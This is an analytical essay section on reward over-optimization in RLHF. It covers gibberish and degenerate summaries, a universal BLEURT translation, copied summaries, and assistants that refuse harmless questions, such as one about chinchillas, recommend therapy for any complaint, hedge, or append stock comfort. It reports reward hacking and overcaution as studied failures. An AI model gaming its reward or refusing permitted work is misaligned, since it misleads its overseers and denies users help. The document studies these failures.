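Ziegler and colleagues also tried the entropy bonus without the other term, aiming for an entropy of 30 nats. Over 24 tokens, that is 1.25 nats per token, about the variety of choosing at random among three or four tokens each time. The policy no longer repeated one string, but it still wrote gibberish. The samples mix the names Liam and Chloe with "Love this ride" and "prisingly", apparently a fragment of "surprisingly". The average score was again about +8.0.

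Rewarding variety did not help because, with only an entropy bonus of weight β, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to exp(r/β), which no longer depends on ρ. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible strings of 24 tokens, and almost none of them are readable. Readable text would dominate only if it earned a far higher reward than the rest, and a sentiment classifier is not trained to reward readability.

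A policy can also pursue a bad target in fluent English, as happened with the sign error in Ziegler and colleagues' code. They attribute the fluency to the KL penalty, whose sign the same bug had flipped as well. Taken literally, this is puzzling. With K for the log ratio, the intended quantity is r − βK, and flipping each term once gives −r + βK, which would pay the policy to move away from natural language. The description makes sense if the penalty changed sign twice, once by itself and once as part of the total:

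−( r + βK ) = −r − βK

The best policy for this quantity gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)·exp(−r(x, y)/β). It favours low-reward text that the starting model, ρ, could plausibly have written. Sexually explicit passages meet both conditions, because novels contain them and raters were told to mark them down. Gibberish may also have had a low reward, but its tiny probability under ρ would have kept the policy from producing it.

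| Quantity maximized | What the policy wrote |
|---|---|
| r | The same gibberish for every printed passage |
| r plus an entropy bonus | Varied gibberish |
| r − βK | Fluent, cheerful continuations |
| −r − βK (the sign error) | Fluent, sexually explicit continuations |

Both gibberish policies trained on the review classifier, whereas the sign error affected a run whose reward reflected the raters' instructions. Ziegler and colleagues print no samples from a policy trained on human comparisons without a penalty. Their gibberish therefore shows what happens when nothing in training keeps the text fluent, but it is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on human comparisons.

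### Summaries 250 nats from the starting model

The direct evidence comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a summarization policy against rm3, an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, and let the policy move about 250 nats from its starting model. Their final policies moved only 14 and 18 nats. Spread over 48 tokens, roughly the longest summary the task allowed, 250 nats is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token had become about 180 times as probable as it was under the starting model.

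The reward model's training data contained nothing like the resulting text. The data had about 47,000 comparisons, only about 2,600 of which included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The most heavily optimized policy in the data was only 3.2 nats from its starting point. The over-optimized policy is one of the series used to plot Stiennon and colleagues' preference curve, at the end of which the reward model's scores are negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

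Best-of-n sampling could not have moved the outputs this far from the starting model. Keeping the best of n draws moves them log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 6.6 nats for 2,048 draws, the most that Stiennon and colleagues tried. Reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109 draws. Experiments that use only best-of-n are therefore unlikely to produce text like this, even if the reward model would score it highly.

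The paper prints eight of the summaries, each beside one written by a person. In one pair, the person wrote that the landlord still hasn't repaired a fridge that broke a month ago, despite numerous discussions. The policy's version begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It then describes effects on the lease "both financially and relationally thoght wise?" and ends with "please pls halp". The policy's other summaries follow much the same template, whether the subject is gymnastics, rent or old scars.

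| Part of the template | Summaries containing it | What raters might like about it |
|---|---|---|
| "despite", followed by a detail and "???" | 8 of 8 | It adds background |
| "negatively effecting" | 8 of 8 | It explains why the problem matters |
| "pls", often with "help" or "halp" | 8 of 8 | It conveys a request for advice |
| "dumbass" | 8 of 8 | It sounds like a forum post |
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 of 8 | Nothing obvious |
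| "stubbornly" | 6 of 8 | It describes someone's attitude |
| "postponees" | 4 of 8 | Nothing that "postpones" would lack |

Stiennon and colleagues call the summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but add that they "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". That seems right for the summaries about the fridge and the rent, and for several others. But if the gist includes who did what, some of the summaries get it wrong. In one case, the human summary is about a replacement at work who watches Netflix all day, while the policy's summary is about an employee who keeps putting off a replacement. In another, a secretive girlfriend becomes a girlfriend who snoops. In a third, someone who lost a job almost a year ago and is deep in debt becomes a "kid" who postpones looking for work for medical reasons.

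The template includes a stubborn person who refuses to do something, and the policy seems to have forced several stories into it. Some of the odd details may instead come from the original posts, which are not printed alongside these samples. An output can mention the right subject and still be a bad summary, even after its spelling is corrected.

### Exaggerated coverage or adversarial spelling

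Much of the template resembles what Stiennon and colleagues told raters to value. Their instructions say that a good summary captures the essence of the post, serves the same purpose and shares its style. Across their models, ratings for coverage (how much of the important information a summary contains) correlated strongly with ratings for overall quality. A summary that squeezes in a motive, a failed compromise and several consequences seems to take coverage to an extreme. Leaving out articles makes room for more of these details within the token limit. The reward model's bias towards longer summaries may also have encouraged the extra detail.

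The pleas for help have a similar explanation, which some evidence supports. On a forum where people ask for advice, a good summary often includes the question. Four of the eight human summaries in the table of samples contain a question, while all eight of the policy's summaries contain "pls". Stiennon and colleagues also added "What should I do?" to the end of human summaries of posts from r/tifu, a forum for embarrassing stories. The question makes little sense there, but a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered version higher about 66% of the time. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters did so only about 26% of the time.

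This test probably used the final 1.3-billion-parameter model rather than rm3, so it does not establish what rm3 rewarded. The researchers also assumed that the unaltered summary was better instead of collecting human ratings. But the test makes an exaggerated preference for requests quite plausible, at least in a small reward model. The slang and swearing could likewise exaggerate forum style, although the researchers' instructions gave style the lowest priority.

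Broken grammar is different, because the instructions also asked for clarity and ranked it above everything except essence. The errors may not have lowered the reward enough to disappear because raters had few chances to penalize them. All the models that Stiennon and colleagues evaluated scored high on coherence, so raters would seldom have chosen between summaries based on readability. The guidelines for rating coherence also put being understandable above being free of grammatical errors. A reward model trained on such data could easily learn to reward details heavily and give grammar almost no weight.

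This would explain why bad grammar barely lowered the policy's reward, but not why the policy kept writing "thoghtwise". The word adds no information, and its appearance in all eight summaries suggests that the reward model scored it highly, which would make it an adversarial input. Alternatively, the word may have spread by chance. The reward model scored only complete summaries, so its scores didn't show which tokens had raised the reward. A useless word that happened to appear in several high-scoring summaries could have been reinforced along with the useful ones. Once the policy wrote it almost every time, there would have been few summaries without it to show that it was unnecessary.

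A first test would be to delete "thoghtwise" from the printed summaries and rescore them with rm3. If the scores stay the same, the word did not affect them and is not a rewarded feature. If they fall, raters should compare ordinary summaries with and without one occurrence of the word. They would almost certainly prefer the summaries without it, which would confirm that the word is an adversarial input. Replacing "postponees" with "postpones" would test the misspelling without changing the meaning.

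To test the effect of the plea, raters should compare ordinary summaries of advice-seeking posts that differ only in whether they end with "please help". If raters like a single plea but dislike the repeated "please pls halp", the degenerate summaries exaggerate a real preference. The same method would work for coverage, using summaries with one, two or several extra details. The preference curve cannot replace these tests because it measures preferences for whole summaries rather than single features.

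Some of the work requires no new ratings. Stiennon and colleagues released their nearly 65,000 human comparisons, so anyone can check whether summaries containing "pls", swearing or misspellings won more often than they lost. A strong association would suggest that rm3 learned to favor the feature from the raters' choices. If summaries with the feature were absent or mostly lost, a blind spot in the network would be more likely.

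Their later data collection also resembles the repeated correction that the commenter on FAR AI's essay had in mind. For the final reward models, they added about 12,000 comparisons involving summaries from policies optimized against rm3 with reinforcement learning, at distances between 3.8 and 19 nats. But the over-optimized samples in the paper all come from optimizing against rm3, so they don't show whether a policy optimized against the final reward model to a distance of 250 nats would have produced the same template, a new one or better summaries.

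### One translation for every sentence

In one machine translation case, the output lost almost all connection with the input. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models to score well on various automatic metrics, including BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings and a large amount of synthetic data. BLEURT scores a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, without using the original sentence. It plays the same role here as a chatbot's reward model, because the translation model is trained to score well on a learned substitute for human judgment.

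Yan and colleagues began with ordinary supervised training on translated sentences. They then used minimum risk training, which minimizes

risk = Σ P(ŷ|x) · Δ(ŷ, y)

where ŷ is a candidate translation of the source sentence x, P(ŷ|x) is its probability under the model, and Δ measures how badly it does on the metric when compared with the reference y. The sum runs over 12 candidates per sentence, found by beam search. Lowering the risk means shifting probability towards the candidates with the best scores, much as reinforcement learning does in RLHF. The basic method has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

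For translation from English into German, the model with the highest BLEURT score often failed to translate. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it produced one German text 689 times and another 386 times, together 36% of the test set. The two texts differ by only one capital letter, and both praise a hotel's excellent location and friendly staff. The text begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("Location of the hotel was basically excellent") and later describes the staff as "hilfehilfsbereit", which is something like "helphelpful" (the German for "helpful" is "hilfsbereit").

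Yan and colleagues also measured how varied the outputs were, using the entropy of the sentence frequencies. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, which is what 3,003 different sentences would give. The trained model's outputs had 6.58 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 96 sentences. The hotel text is a "universal" translation under BLEURT, meaning that it scores highly even against unrelated references. BLEURT values mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the text scored 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine.

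The failure was visible in other metrics. BLEURT rose by 15% over the run, while BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference, fell by 100%. COMET and UniTE, two other metrics trained on human judgments, fell from positive values to well below zero. No human ratings of the hotel text are reported, but a hotel review is plainly not a translation of a sentence about something else. The text counts as adversarial input because it doesn't match the source, and praise for the staff would be acceptable if the original sentence contained it.

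Early in the run, before the collapse, COMET and UniTE scores improved along with BLEURT. The model apparently became better at translating and then found the universal text, so a run in which scores rise and then fall can end in an adversarial input.

The hotel theme probably comes from the English–German training data, where Yan and colleagues found many similar hotel reviews, including repeated statements that the room was clean and comfortable. The translation model could therefore produce such sentences easily, even for an unrelated source. The researchers suggest that BLEURT tolerates them because its own training data derive from translation corpora, so it may overrate text that is common there. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not repeat the training without the reviews.

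The failure also depended on the direction of translation. Optimizing BLEURT sharply lowered scores on the other metrics when the model translated out of English, but not when it translated into English. BLEURT may be more reliable for English text. Alternatively, the models translating into English may have stopped improving before they found an exploit, in which case the metric could still have one. Their BLEURT scores peaked after only 100 training steps for German to English and 550 for Chinese to English, compared with 5,750 for English to German and 3,500 for English to Chinese.

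In the same experiments, a metric called BARTScore led to long repetitions of "Mallorca!" This is closer to the usual idea of gibberish, but it is weaker evidence about RLHF because BARTScore did not learn from human ratings. It scores text by its probability under a language model, and Yan and colleagues think it tends to favour sentences that are easy to generate.

They tested two ways of preventing the collapse under BLEURT. One was to keep some supervised training on the reference translations:

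loss = λ · (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) · (supervised loss)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the metrics trained on human judgments improved and the others stayed stable. The supervised term acts similarly to the KL penalty in RLHF, but it pulls the model towards human translations rather than its own earlier outputs.

The alternative was to optimize BLEURT together with a second metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which compares the words of the translation and the reference using a pretrained language model. Both combinations restored the entropy to 11.55 bits, so the repeated sentences disappeared. The second metric could help because it did not share BLEURT's error, which suggests that the error is specific to BLEURT rather than one that every metric trained on human ratings would learn. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot reveal a flaw common to all the metrics, and a policy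 trained on a combination of them could still exploit such a flaw.

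## Copying from the input

In Ziegler and colleagues' main summarization experiments, the policy copied whole sentences from the text it was supposed to summarize. Raters preferred these copies to summaries written by people.

### Smart copiers

Ziegler and colleagues used the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which contains Reddit posts with summaries by the posters, and the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which contains news articles with short highlights. They cut each text to 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" and let GPT-2 continue for up to 75 tokens. The main policies started from plain GPT-2, which had not been trained on the human-written summaries.

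The researchers trained the main policies using 60,000 labels collected online (during reinforcement learning). Raters hired through the labelling company Scale AI judged outputs from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as labels came in, so that it would keep up with the policy's changing text. The commenter on FAR AI's essay proposed a similar remedy for adversarial inputs.

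For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-2 to imitate the human-written summaries, then ran RLHF from that supervised model as well. The copying rates below follow from figures in OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). A summary counted as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model and dataset.

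| Source of summaries | Sentences copied whole, TL;DR | Sentences copied whole, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| RLHF from plain GPT-2 | 71% | 98% | 26/30 | 29/30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8/30 | 19/30 |
| RLHF from supervised model | 6% | 30% | 11/30 | 20/30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | – | – |

Some of the copies are passable summaries. For an article about a solar-powered plane stuck in China, the policy copied the first two sentences, which cover the main news. Others are worse. In one Reddit comment, the writer argued that nobody yet knew what had gone wrong with an election's vote counts, and gave an invented example in which a machine shows 120 votes and officials report 100. The policy copied the example almost word for word but dropped the "E.g." in front of it, so the summary presents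 a hypothetical as fact and leaves out the argument.

Ziegler and colleagues call the policies "smart copiers" because they copied selectively from the input. The news policy began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Fully charged:". Plain GPT-2 also tended not to copy these openings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward.

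The policy that started from the supervised model ended up copying far less, which is harder to explain. The supervised model copied about as often as plain GPT-2 on TL;DR and twice as often on news, so this policy had at least as many copied sentences to reinforce. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they warn, about a different comparison, that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human raters is expensive.

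### What the raters chose

Ziegler and colleagues compared two sources of summaries by asking three raters to pick the best summary of each of 1,024 texts, with the majority deciding. In this table, "policy" means the one trained with RLHF from plain GPT-2.

| Comparison | First option wins, TL;DR | First option wins, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
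| Policy or RLHF from supervised model | 80% | 74% |
| Policy or first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences or human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

On both datasets, the policy lost to a rule that uses no model, and it scored lower than the supervised model on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with the human-written summaries. Raters had nevertheless strongly preferred the policy to the supervised model.

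Some of the human-written summaries on TL;DR were easy to beat. One Reddit user summarized a long post about a musician as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Length may have helped too, because the policy's summaries shown to raters had at least 55 tokens, while Reddit users had no minimum. Neither point explains why the copies also beat the paraphrases written by the policy that started from the supervised model.

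### Accuracy and shortcuts

The instructions asked raters to choose a summary that was useful, accurately stated the important points and made sense on its own. Raters were to mark a summary down if it added information not in the source or, for news, included quotations that did not appear there verbatim. The instructions did not mention copying.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Plain GPT-2 occasionally copied, and because those summaries were accurate, the raters' choices reinforced the copying. When models paraphrased, they often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made the summary false. This explains why copies beat the other models' summaries, but not why they beat summaries by people, which OpenAI described as accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

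The second explanation is that raters wanted to work fast and chose summaries that copied because they could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source. OpenAI described the raters' rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." This explanation is an inference from the results, since neither the paper nor the announcement reports how long raters took or what they said about their choices.

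The quality checks were poorly suited to catching this shortcut. Scale AI mixed in test questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. These questions used outputs from the untrained model, which rarely copied whole sentences, so they probably seldom tested how freelancers rated copied summaries. The test questions also became distinguishable from the real ones as the policy changed. Online collection left little time for other checks because labels were typically due within about 30 minutes. By the time Scale AI identified a poor rater, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

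### Did raters share a standard of their own?

The agreement rates offer some evidence on whether raters were careless or had a different idea of a good summary. Two of the researchers answered 100 questions for each of two tasks. Ziegler and colleagues calculated how often two people picked the same one of four outputs, which would happen 25% of the time if they were guessing.

Suppose that raters were only careless, so that each applied the researchers' standard with probability q and otherwise guessed. If two researchers agree with probability a, then

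researcher and rater agree: 25% + q(a − 25%)

two raters agree: 25% + q²(a − 25%)

The first equation gives q, and the second then predicts how often two raters should agree.

| Who is choosing | Positive sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| Researcher and rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| Two raters, predicted from carelessness | 35% | 30% |

On the sentiment task, carelessness explains the figures fairly well. On TL;DR, raters agreed with each other much more often than it predicts, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers did not. The researcher–rater figure has a margin of 5 points, but raising it to 43% lifts the prediction only to 34%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for researcher and rater on TL;DR. That matches the appendix's figure for two raters, so it probably comes from the wrong row.)

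These questions also used only outputs from the untrained model, so the shared standard may have been a preference for something other than copied sentences, such as longer summaries. Taking the same measurement on the trained policy's outputs would have been more useful.

### An unwanted rater preference

Copying is best described as an unwanted rater preference, because the reward model appears to have predicted its raters correctly. On both datasets, raters preferred the policy's heavily copied summaries to those of the policy with a supervised start, which copied much less. They most liked summaries made up of the input's first three sentences, which are entirely copied. If the reward model had exaggerated the raters' preference for copying, their approval should have fallen at some point as copying increased.

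Ziegler and colleagues do not report how the reward model scored the human-written summaries or the first three sentences. If it scored the policy's summaries above the first three sentences, it was wrong about which sentences raters wanted. If it scored them below, the policy had not yet learned to produce the text that the reward model rated highest.

Online collection could not correct this, because the same pool of raters judged each new set of copies and approved of them.

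The raters' preference for accuracy, which they were instructed to have, surely contributed to the result, but it does not seem to explain all of it. If they had cared only about accuracy, they should have been roughly indifferent between a copy and an accurate summary by a person. The policy also did not take their preference too far by their own standard, because they did not dislike the copies.

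That reply assumes that the human-written summaries were accurate, which is doubtful for news. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters more carefully, and those raters also preferred the first three sentences of CNN/Daily Mail articles to the human-written highlights, scoring them 6.23 and 5.54 out of 7 on average. Adjusting for length cut the first figure to 5.68. The researchers examined the 20 of 143 cases in which raters had favoured the copied sentences by three points or more. Ten of the highlights contained information missing from the article, and 13 omitted a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. The researchers judged the raters' choices reasonable. OpenAI's earlier praise for the human-written summaries therefore looks too generous for news, and the 2019 raters may sometimes have been right to prefer copies of news text.

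The researchers also favoured some copying. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of TL;DR summaries from one supervised model, researchers chose the summary with more wording from the post 62.3% of the time, and raters did so 58.0% of the time. If the researchers had supplied all the labels in 2019, wholesale copying might well have counted as an exaggerated preference, since they seem to like a little copying and dislike a lot. It still counts as an unwanted preference in the actual case, where raters trained the reward model.

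The most informative missing test would compare copied sentences with an accurate paraphrase of the same content and length. If the 2019 raters had chosen each equally often, accuracy would explain their preference, and copying would only have been the policy's way of being accurate. A clear preference for the copied version would support the shortcut explanation.

### Changes to the labelling in 2020

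OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters in the 2019 project often gave high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average. For the new project, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which gave them less reason to rush, although candidates still had to meet a minimum speed.

Stiennon and colleagues also stopped collecting labels online. They alternated between sending raters large batches of comparisons and retraining the models on everything collected so far, which left time to check the labels. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a shared chat room and discuss disagreements on video calls. The researchers dismissed the worst-performing raters.

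Raters now had to write down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, which seems well aimed at the copying shortcut. They therefore had to read the summary as an ordinary reader would before they could search the post for its sentences. The new instructions ranked essence first and accuracy only third, and asked for concise summaries. The published excerpt still contains no rule against copying.

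In 2020, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on summaries from a supervised model, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 77% is not directly comparable with the 38% from 2019, because these comparisons had two options and guessing would give 50%. After subtracting chance agreement, which makes the comparison fairer, raters' agreement with researchers on TL;DR was about a third of researchers' agreement with each other in 2019 and slightly higher than it in 2020.

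A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, worried that the same raters seemed to have both supplied the training labels and judged the final policies. Such raters will favour a model trained on their own preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had called this kind of evaluation "perilous" in their own work. The 2020 figures partly reduce the concern, because raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time on the main final evaluation as well.

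Copying did not become dominant again. Stiennon and colleagues measured it as the share of a summary's word pairs that also occur, in the same order, in the post, which gives higher figures than counting whole copied sentences. On TL;DR, the supervised models scored about 49%. RLHF raised the figure to 53.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy and lowered it to 46.0% for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Models that had only been pretrained scored between 61% and 76%.

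Better rating may not be the main reason the 2020 policies copied less. They all started from supervised models, and policies that started this way in 2019 had a copying rate of only 6% on TL;DR, even with the old raters. The 2020 models were also larger, and the researchers had filtered the dataset to keep only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens.

There is better evidence that the raters' preferences changed. In 2019, raters chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the human-written summary 97% of the time. The trained raters of 2020 gave simple copying methods poor scores on TL;DR, though the filtering had probably improved the human-written summaries they were compared with. The new reward models separated copies from human-written summaries less clearly. The larger one scored the human-written summary above the first two sentences of the post 73.8% of the time, but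 above the first three only 56.4% of the time, which suggests that it rewarded length or coverage more than copying itself. Running the 2020 procedure from a model that had never trained on human-written summaries, as in the main 2019 runs, would show how much of the improvement came from the raters.

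## Hedging, refusal, reassurance and flattery

The instructions given to raters mattered just as much when developers moved from summaries to chat assistants. By 2022, researchers were describing assistants that refused to discuss sensitive subjects, recommended therapy to annoyed users, or repeatedly ended replies with the same words of comfort. Unlike gibberish, each of these behaviors would be appropriate in some conversations. Classifying them requires knowing whether raters like a small amount of the behavior, whether they would still choose the final output, and whether they understood what they were choosing.

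### Therapy for every complaint

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes assistants that Anthropic trained on two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the assistant for help and picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red teaming) and picked the worse reply.

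Bai and colleagues found that many of their early RLHF policies gave "the same exaggerated responses to all remotely sensitive questions", recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the usual range. A policy can score well on a hostile prompt just by recognizing it and replying with something like "I can't answer that".

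The labelling made this worse. Crowdworkers always picked the more harmful reply, so hostile conversations deteriorated as they went on, and the data contained few good replies after the first turn. The comparisons therefore taught the policy only what to avoid. The researchers had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it.

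The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy. In the paper's main set-up, the penalty coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually below 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 moves the predicted preference between two replies from 50% to only 52.5%.

Raters would presumably welcome a suggestion of professional help for a user in real distress. The problem is therefore more that the advice appears in too many conversations than that a single reply contains too much of it. One possible cause is a reward model that fails to distinguish conversations that call for the advice from those that don't. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A model trained on both has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt before it can score a reply.

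Suppose that raters prefer a cautious stock reply in 95% of comparisons on hostile prompts and in 20% on ordinary ones. If the wording of a prompt leaves a probability p that it is hostile, the best prediction is that raters prefer the stock reply with probability

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

This passes 50% at p = 0.4. A reward model that predicts its raters' preferences as accurately as the prompt's wording allows would therefore favour the stock reply on some prompts that are more likely to be ordinary than hostile.

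Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by including a larger share of helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement learning, which suggests a different cause. If the reward model had scored therapy advice highly on ordinary complaints, more training on ordinary prompts should have reinforced it. Part of the trouble was probably that the policy had learned caution on hostile prompts and carried it over to prompts where caution brought little reward. Such replies would still be failures, but not reward hacking. To decide between the explanations, one would need the reward model's scores for the therapy advice and for a normal sympathetic answer to the same complaint.

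### Evasion and hedging

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and a single objectionable question could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

For the new evaluation, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful, open reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, crowdworkers gave the assistant trained on the old preferences lower harmlessness ratings as its training went on. The researchers suspect that it was becoming increasingly evasive. Its reward model still reflected the old instructions.

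The original raters therefore had an unwanted preference for evasive responses, and the reward model learned it. The same reward model was wrong by the new raters' standards. This did not require deceiving the raters, since a rater can easily see that "I can't answer that" is not an answer.

The comparison is confounded because Anthropic also changed where it found its workers. The main text of *Constitutional AI* says that workers in the old task chose the more harmless reply, while the earlier paper says that they chose the more harmful one. A footnote in *Constitutional AI* acknowledges the earlier paper's version and suggests that this choice may have contributed to the evasiveness.

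According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons, sometimes hedged even when a question had a fairly clear answer. The researchers partly blamed their labelling. They had encouraged raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and raters may have rewarded hedging more widely than intended.

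If raters preferred hedged answers even when the question was clear, the hedging reflected an unwanted preference of theirs. If they preferred caution only where there was real doubt, the reward model exaggerated that preference. Asking the same raters to choose between a plain correct answer and a hedged version would show which explanation is right.

The noncommittal answers of text-davinci-002 give some support to the first possibility. The model was trained only to imitate examples, some of which raters had scored highly, so the raters' choices may have been enough to produce the hedging.

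### Comfort for hostile questions

*Constitutional AI* also reports a new kind of stock reply. Its main method replaced human judgments of harmlessness with those of a language model, which chose between two replies according to a written principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices of the more helpful reply, then trained the assistant against it.

Over-trained assistants could be too harsh or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most red-teaming prompts. In one printed sample, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The assistant answers that the idea is completely false and deeply harmful, then adds, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are", and offers to listen if the user wants to talk more.

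A line of comfort would suit someone who was upset, and a model might choose it when applying the principle that favoured the reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. No human judgments of harmlessness went into the reward, so we can't tell from it whether people would make the same choice. Crowdworkers rated the new assistants as more harmless than those trained with ordinary RLHF, but they were judging whole replies rather than the comforting line alone.

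Comparing replies one conversation at a time also makes it hard to detect that a stock phrase is overused. A rater who sees the phrase once may find it kind, and only someone who reads many conversations will notice that it is nearly always there. The reward has the same limitation because it is computed separately for each reply, with no penalty for giving every user the same ending. Even a reward model that predicted its raters' judgments perfectly could therefore encourage boilerplate.

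Even if a comforting ending raised the reward only slightly, the KL penalty would do little to keep it rare. Suppose the ending raises the reward by 0.1. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, which the researchers appear to have kept from their earlier work, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that ending by exp(0.1/0.001), or about 10^43, although real training stops far short of this optimum.

If raters like the line each time they see it and dislike only its repetition, it is an exaggerated preference across conversations. If they find even a single use out of place after a racist question, it is an adversarial input on such prompts. Raters could test the second possibility by scoring the printed reply with and without its ending. To test the first, they would have to read a series of conversations and judge them as a group.

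The researchers describe several changes that seemed to help, judging by samples. They rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory replies, and used 16 principles instead of relying on one. They also trained the reward model on less extreme labels. Let t be the labelling model's probability that the first reply is better, and d the difference between the two rewards. The loss is

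loss = −t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d)

and it is lowest at d = log(t/(1 − t)). A label of 0.99 asks for a difference of 4.6, and no finite difference fully satisfies a label of 1. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which asks for a difference of at most 0.41. Without this limit, the assistants learned to give more extreme replies.

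With smaller differences, the policy gains less reward by adding more comfort or condemnation. Smaller differences also reduce the weight of harmlessness relative to the human judgments of helpfulness and strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward. The improvement therefore does not show that overconfident labels caused the stock phrases.

### Refusing to discuss chinchillas

Some refusals make no sense for the prompt. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) prints three from a policy that started as Vicuna, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Its reply to a question about keeping a chinchilla as a pet began with an apology that it could not fulfil the request, followed by a lecture on human dignity and the rule of law, and then a loop of advice to "reach out for help and support". It gave similar replies to questions about the value of imported cars and about leaving food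 out for wild deer.

The researchers trained the reward model on the public comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant project. The advice to seek help therefore appeared in two groups' experiments, which used different starting models but the same source of human judgments. This suggests that the comparisons encourage it. The wording, especially the phrase "As an AI language model", may owe more to Vicuna. A general tendency for longer answers to earn more reward could also have helped lengthen the loops.

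This policy trained without a KL penalty. A policy trained with the penalty against the same kind of reward model answered all three questions normally, as did one trained against InfoRM, the reward model Miao and colleagues propose. InfoRM compresses each reply into a short list of numbers before scoring it, to try to discard information that does not help predict preferences.

The printed refusals were probably not typical. On the helpfulness test prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, the policy with the standard reward model lost to the InfoRM policy in 54.5% of comparisons, tied in 33.5% and won in 12%. A policy that refused every question would be very unlikely to tie or win that often.

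Miao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to identify overoptimized replies, but their guidelines listed excessive caution as one of the signs, so GPT-4's labels are not independent evidence that caution is a failure. The comments printed beside the replies about cars and deer are even weaker evidence, because both are about a lack of information on chinchillas. Still, few readers would need a judge to see that these replies fail.

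To detect such failures during training, the researchers grouped the policy's replies by their compressed representations and measured how far each group had moved from the starting model's replies. With C_i for a group and d_i for the distance from its centre to the nearest reply by the starting model, their index is

CSI = Σ |C_i| · d_i

On the helpfulness prompts, the index for the standard policy rose suddenly between 600 and 700 training steps and stayed high. This looks more like a switch to a new kind of reply than a gradual increase in caution. The clustering may make the rise look more sudden than it was, because the index can jump when the algorithm first separates a group.

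Raters would not want any refusal or crisis advice in reply to a question about chinchillas. These replies are therefore adversarial inputs to the reward model, even if the error came from a preference that raters do have in other conversations. A person in distress might welcome one offer of support but dislike twenty, so repeated offers could count as an exaggerated preference in that conversation.

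*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) still lists over-cautious replies as a form of reward hacking, and extends the earlier work to four language models and 15 datasets. Its new measure can flag a reply if fewer than 1% of ordinary replies would be expected to be at least as unusual. Developers can use it to detect when a policy has started writing something new, but they still have to ask raters whether the new replies are ones they like.

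### Flattery in GPT-4o

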